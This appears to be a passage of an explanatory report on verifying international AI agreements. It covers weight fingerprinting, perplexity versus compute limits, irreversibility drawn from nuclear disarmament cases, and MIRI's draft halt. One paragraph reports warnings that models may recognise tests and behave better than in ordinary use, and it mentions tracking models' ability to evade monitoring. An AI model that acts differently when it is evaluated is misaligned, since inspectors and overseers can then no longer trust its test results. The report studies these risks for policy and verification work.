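Some agreements might limit what models can do instead of how much computing goes into them. Inspectors would then have to test models, after first checking that the developer had given them the right one. They could check this with a fingerprint, a short string of characters that a standard formula produces from the weights. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, but nobody can work out the weights from it. The developer would hand over the fingerprint when training ended. The test would then run in a protected area of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. Software there would recompute the fingerprint and confirm that it matched the one the developer had handed over. Inspectors could later make the same check on the model that customers use.

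The developer would not have to reveal the weights. According to Lawfare, cryptographers have found ways for one party to run agreed code on private data and prove to another that it did so correctly, while revealing only the result. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions for AI soon, but think that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced government. The fingerprint shows that two files are the same, but not that the declared training run produced them, so inspectors would still need to rerun parts of the training. Because developers update their models often, the parties would also have to agree on which changes require a new test.

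Even a test of the right model can mislead if the model recognises the test and behaves better than it would in ordinary use. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem with plutonium, because measuring its neutron emissions doesn't change them. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that models will probably become more aware of when developers are evaluating them, and that the main current methods of auditing their behaviour will become less effective. A model that suspects it is being tested won't necessarily act differently, but inspectors can no longer assume that good behaviour in a test will continue outside it.

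### Compute or perplexity

Pachocki's warning was part of an essay, published in November 2026, that proposed a different quantity to limit. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that developers should therefore compare how well their models predict. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability p to each token that could come next. Over a text of N tokens, its loss is

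L = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p for each token that actually came next

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Better models have lower perplexity.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He expects new transformative abilities when log-perplexity (the L above) reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's measure. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the recent rate, models would pass through that range in about seven weeks, which might leave negotiators little time to set a limit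 there.

These figures come from text in OpenAI's own codebase, so other developers can't directly compare theirs. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token and would make them appear closer to a limit. OpenAI employees answered that this was easy to correct, and it probably is. Developers could, for instance, measure loss per character on a text they all share.

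Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, raised more serious objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but pointed out that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems. In Kaplan's comparisons, which appear in 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of general capability, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

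Kaplan also thinks a developer could make its model's loss look worse while barely reducing the model's real ability. He expects the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. He would also track general capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

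Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence of how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. Among reasoning models with public weights and the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as among the best open models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, still think the limit would help, provided outside auditors could read the training code and data and check for manipulation.

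Perplexity is closer than compute to what worries people, since two training runs of the same size can produce very different models. But compute is much easier for a foreign government to verify, because chips occupy buildings and use electricity. To measure perplexity, inspectors need the developer to make the model available for testing, and they can't test a model they don't know about. An international limit on perplexity would therefore still need chip accounting to rule out secret models, whereas a limit on compute could work without perplexity tests.

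### Whether the problems are manageable

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) argues that, with enough preparation, none of the main foreseeable problems in verifying AI treaties would be harder than those governments managed in nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, so disclosing the location of data centres should not be impossible. Baker's rough calculations put the direct cost of inspections at or below what states accept for nuclear safeguards. States also lacked precedents for nuclear inspections at first and built them gradually, inspecting intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. The preparation would require engineers to develop secure and affordable ways to verify chips without exposing private data, and governments to set up a limited inspection system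 that they could expand quickly.

Baker finds that the strongest systems for nuclear safeguards, arms reductions and test bans have had no known major failures. But they faced only a few known attempts at serious violations, and a violation that nobody detected would not appear in the record. Each system also followed a weaker one, and Iraq nearly built a bomb before governments strengthened safeguards. With AI, governments may have less time to learn from failure.

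Fujimoto and Benz, who write about military AI, are more doubtful. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. They think AI has no equivalent that can detect harmful outcomes before they occur. Researchers are studying what happens inside models, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

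The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Baker writes about chips and Fujimoto and Benz write about behaviour. Inspectors can count chips and measure their power use, and experts from rival countries could agree on the results. Inspectors have no comparable measurement to show whether a model is dangerous. This favours agreements that limit compute, at least at first, even though governments fear what the models might do. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that proving a training run stayed under a limit does not prove that the limit reduces the risk.

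Panda expects the main obstacles to be political, as they were for nuclear weapons, but still wants technical work to begin before an agreement is in sight. American and Soviet scientists did such work together in the Joint Verification Experiments of 1988, measuring nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The United States and China could try something similar by repeating samples of each other's less sensitive training runs in a shared data centre, even if neither had accepted a limit.

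## Irreversibility and the cost of going back

Inspectors can show that a state is keeping a limit, but they can't stop it from changing its mind. How much that matters depends on what the state has given up and how quickly it could get that back. Under the tests proposed in 2018, a step's irreversibility depends on how costly, difficult and slow it would be to undo, and how likely others would be to notice.

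It makes sense to apply the four tests together, because a five-year rebuilding time protects nobody if other states discover the effort only in the fifth year, and early detection helps little if the violator can finish within a week.

### Five levels of disarmament

*Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2011) arranges VERTIC's five end states as levels, each including the measures before it. The last column gives the closest time estimates from Mayhew and colleagues, who generally counted a state as rearmed once it had ten weapons.

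| Level | What the state gives up | Time this adds to rearming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assembled warheads, and production of material for new ones | Little, since the old pits can go into new warheads |
| 2 | The pits | Months to a year if a pit factory still works |
| 3 | All highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, with inspectors monitoring every nuclear facility | At least two to five years |
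| 4 | All plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, including civilian ones | Five to ten years, perhaps longer |
| 5 | All nuclear facilities, including power reactors | No separate estimate |

The effect of each measure depends on what else the state keeps. Closing an enrichment plant does little if the state keeps tonnes of enriched uranium, and destroying the uranium does little if the plant can replace it. Cliff and colleagues think it is best to give up both, because fissile material is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. But Mayhew and colleagues expect countries that rely on nuclear power to resist this strongly.

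The IAEA never settled when material becomes "practically irrecoverable", but in 1994 the US National Academy of Sciences proposed a workable standard for plutonium from weapons. Under its "spent fuel standard", this plutonium should be about as hard to recover as the plutonium in spent fuel from ordinary power stations. Making it even harder to recover would add little security, because a state that wanted plutonium would turn to the spent fuel instead. Under this standard, a measure is judged against the next easiest route to the same weapon, and AI measures can sensibly be judged in the same way.

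### What happened to the uranium, plutonium and missiles

The greatest success was a 1993 agreement under which Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium and sold it to the United States as fuel for power stations. American monitors could not watch workers take warheads apart or cut up the uranium cores, but they took radiation measurements between stages and observed the dilution. Russian monitors watched American factories make the fuel. Using the diluted uranium in a weapon would have required enriching it again, which became impractical once it had been through an American reactor. The agreement was therefore irreversible for those 500 tonnes, but Russia kept its enrichment plants and could still produce more.

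Plutonium was harder because nearly any mixture of its isotopes can be used in a weapon, so diluting it with other isotopes doesn't work. In 2000 the two countries agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes each, together enough for about 8,500 bombs at the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms per bomb. They planned to turn the plutonium into reactor fuel or mix it with highly radioactive waste. *The Irreversibility Paradox* (Rodgers and Williams, 2023) describes how the American part failed. The fuel factory ran far over budget, President Obama cancelled it in 2016, and the United States planned instead to dilute the plutonium with other materials and bury it. Russia objected that someone could dig it up again, and suspended the agreement that year.

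Russia formally withdrew from the plutonium disposition agreement in October 2025. According to IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025), the 2016 decree that suspended the agreement also prohibited any military use of the plutonium, and this pledge still appears to be in force. Another decree could revoke it. Nuclear-news' *Nuclear Startups Are in “Advanced Negotiations” to Buy Cold War Plutonium* (2026) reports that the Trump administration is negotiating with companies that would turn more than 50 tons of weapons-grade plutonium into commercial fuel. Using it in reactors would be harder to undo than burying it, but critics worry about weaker oversight while private companies hold it.

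The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows what can happen when inspections end before the ban they support. It prohibited American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed all of theirs within three years and smashed the warhead bodies, although each could keep the nuclear devices inside. Inspections continued for another ten years. The parties then ended them, citing cost, but kept the ban. By 2008 Russia was testing missiles that the United States believed broke the treaty, while Russia accused the United States of installing prohibited launchers at missile defence sites. The two countries did not make proper use of the treaty's commission for such disputes, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

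Mayhew and colleagues blame the lack of inspections for letting suspicions grow. Rodgers and Williams put more weight on Russian ambitions and a changed security environment. Both explanations are plausible. Inspectors might have exposed a violation sooner, but they could hardly have stopped Russia from wanting the missiles. After destroying their old missiles, both countries also still had engineers who could design replacements.

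South Africa went much further. It dismantled its small arsenal before it invited the IAEA, so inspectors had to check the work afterwards. They confirmed that the fissile material was under safeguards and that the state had destroyed the other weapon components, closed the facilities, and destroyed or converted the equipment. An IAEA report also records the destruction of the programme's software, which Mayhew and colleagues think would be much harder today. By 1995 the agency had found no sign that anything was missing. The people were harder to deal with. Sixteen former weapons experts threatened to sell what they knew, and later admitted they had been bluffing to get a better retirement package.

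South Africa has not rearmed, but the technical measures are probably only part of the reason. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, told Rodgers and Williams that agreements on fissile material succeeded because neither side needed to make new plutonium. South Africa also seems to have had little reason to rebuild its bombs.

### Wanting a way out

Governments want their rivals to be bound permanently while keeping some freedom for themselves. Rodgers and Williams call this the "irreversibility paradox". Nearly all arms control treaties address it with a clause that lets a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". North Korea used such a clause to leave the NPT in 2003, and the United States used one to leave the treaty limiting missile defences and later another to leave the INF Treaty. Senator Sam Nunn had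 urged President Reagan to insist on the INF Treaty's clause because he feared that the United States might one day need the missiles to offset Soviet tanks.

Rodgers and Williams also conclude from six agreements that the more flexible ones last longer, but there is little evidence for this. By their account only the Biological Weapons Convention was still working relatively well in 2023, and the Soviet Union had violated it from the start. Exit clauses are so common that they can't explain why some treaties outlast others. The cases better support the weaker claim that governments often won't sign a treaty they can't leave. Flexibility also has a drawback. New START had an end date, and Kennedy (2026), in *Arms control, risk reduction, and the art of the possible*, finds that Washington and Moscow have both said they are open to a new deal but have taken no steps towards one.

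Some people think the irreversibility principle itself hinders disarmament. The 2018 paper that proposed the four tests acknowledged that a state may refuse a step it can't take back if it suspects others of cheating. Cliff and colleagues discuss a bolder argument by the writer Jonathan Schell, that if every disarmed state could rebuild its weapons, each would know it had little to gain by rearming first because the others could quickly follow. The National Academy of Sciences objected that permitted weapons work would make secret work harder to detect, and that states might rush to rearm in a crisis. Schell's argument is therefore strongest when rebuilding is slow for everyone and hard to hide.

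New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* criticizes supporters of disarmament for giving irreversibility an "all but totemic importance". It counters Isaiah's prophecy of swords beaten into ploughshares with Joel's call to beat ploughshares into swords. This is a fair warning against calling any disarmament final, but it doesn't justify making rearmament easy.

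### The four tests applied to AI

Researchers have not yet measured how hard AI commitments would be to undo. The entries below are illustrative judgements, not findings from the literature, and apply to each measure as if a state took it alone.

| Measure | Cost of going back | Difficulty | Time | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting weights | A new training run, or almost nothing if a copy survives | Low for an experienced developer | Minutes with a copy, otherwise weeks or months | Very low for a hidden copy |
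| Storing chips under seal | Very low | Low | Days or weeks | High while inspectors have access |
| Destroying chips | The price of new chips | Moderate while factories still make them | Months or years | Fairly high, since few factories make them |
| Closing chip plants | Very high | High, since a plant needs specialised machines and staff | Years | High |
| Halting research | Low | Low while the researchers are available | Almost none to restart, longer to catch up | Low for small teams |

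Deleting weights is probably the weakest of these measures, even though it looks final, because deletion is so hard to prove. Inspectors can account for plutonium partly by comparing what a reactor should have produced with what is in storage. This method doesn't work for weights, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged and creates no shortage to find. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a wallet-sized drive. Inspectors could check the model's fingerprint and watch the company wipe its servers, but they could not rule out that someone had copied the weights a week earlier.

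Deleting a model may achieve little, even if the developer does it honestly. By the logic of the spent fuel standard, the value of deletion depends on how hard it is to get an equally capable model by the next easiest route. A developer that still has its code, data and chips can train another one, and if a comparable model is available to download, the deletion doesn't delay anyone.

Publishing a model's weights comes closer than any other step in AI to being irreversible in the dictionary sense, and it works against an agreement. A government can order websites to remove a model, but it can't find every copy already downloaded. Users can also improve a published model with far less computing than its original training required. A later agreement could therefore do little to reduce publicly available capabilities below those of the best published model. This is a good reason to restrict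 the release of dangerous models before negotiators settle what to do about chips.

Chips relate to chip plants much as enriched uranium relates to enrichment plants. A state that destroys its chips but can still buy more loses only the time needed to replace them, and a state that closes its plants still has its existing chips. Destroying the chips and closing the plants would be roughly like VERTIC's fourth level, and would meet similar resistance, because advanced chip plants also make chips for phones and ordinary computers.

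Knowledge would survive any of these measures. Some of the skill needed to build nuclear weapons exists only in people, such as the machinists who make the components, and may disappear if they die without training successors. AI knowledge seems less likely to fade. Researchers have published many of the methods, permitted AI work would keep most of the skills in use, and newcomers can learn the methods from existing models. Skill in running the largest training runs might fade, because nobody would be practising it. The moratorium on nuclear tests is a partial parallel. Mayhew and colleagues cite Nick Ritchie's argument that states accepted it because they kept a plausible way to return to testing, but that the longer they go without testing, the closer a return would come to reinventing the capability.

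### How a fixed compute limit weakens

A limit on computing becomes easier to break as training methods improve. On the assumptions used earlier, a prohibited run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 9,600 chips for a month. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that developers become about six times more efficient each year. After two years, a model of the same ability would need

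9,600 ÷ 6² ≈ 270 chips

After three years it would need about 44. In a country with a million declared chips, the gap inspectors would have to notice would shrink from nearly 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent in two years.

The limit also becomes looser for those who obey it. After two years, a legal run just below 10^25 FLOP could produce a model that would have taken about 3.6×10^26 FLOP to train when the agreement began. A company could then follow every rule and still reach capabilities that the parties had meant to prevent.

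These figures may overstate the problem. The estimate comes from years in which companies could experiment freely, and a ban on large runs would probably slow efficiency gains. But even if efficiency only doubled each year, the number of chips needed would fall from 9,600 to 2,400 in two years. The parties could regularly lower the limit, restrict research into more efficient methods, or do both.

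### MIRI's proposed halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, combines these responses in its 2025 draft agreement. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. States would have to report runs above 10^22 FLOP in advance, and a technical body could revise the thresholds. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The parties would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

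The draft's chip threshold depends heavily on its research ban. At the rate assumed in the earlier calculation, 16 chips would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations. If training became six times more efficient each year, after two years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 50 days. Yet the research ban is the hardest part of the agreement to check, because a small team can test many ideas with few chips. MIRI accepts that new development methods could make the agreement less effective, and that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

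By the four tests, monitored chips resemble plutonium pits in a guarded store. A government that expelled the inspectors would still have the chips, the buildings and the staff. Other governments would notice at once, but they might have only weeks to respond.

Greater irreversibility is not an obvious remedy, because MIRI wants the halt to last only until AI development can proceed safely, whereas nuclear disarmament is supposed to be permanent. If the parties destroyed the world's chip plants and researchers then solved the safety problems, everyone would wait years for benefits that had become safe to pursue. Governments would also be less likely to sign, as the irreversibility paradox suggests. But a temporary halt still has to restrain a government that decides on its own that the danger has passed. Reversing it should therefore be slow and visible, but not so difficult that the halt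 is close to permanent.

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist, proposed disabling warheads by pushing steel wire through the small tube that leads into the hollow pit. The warhead could not explode until someone took it apart, cut open the pit and remade it. Cliff and colleagues report that this could in principle disable thousands of warheads in a few weeks, and that inspectors could confirm it with an image of one square inch of the pit.

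For AI, the parties might remove the equipment that links large numbers of chips and store it in another country. Small groups of chips could still run existing models, but their owner would need to replace the equipment before starting a large training run. It is uncertain how long this would take, though a country that makes its own networking equipment could replace it faster.

A delay of this kind would also reduce the danger of a race in a crisis. If every party needed six months to resume training, a government that heard a rumour of cheating could spend a week checking it without falling far behind. If every party could resume within a week, each would have a strong reason to start first.

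The parties would still have to agree on who decides that development has become safe. If the decision had to be unanimous, one government could prolong the halt indefinitely, much as single governments have blocked agreement at NPT conferences. If a majority could decide, the United States or China might be outvoted on a matter it considered vital, and would probably leave the agreement.
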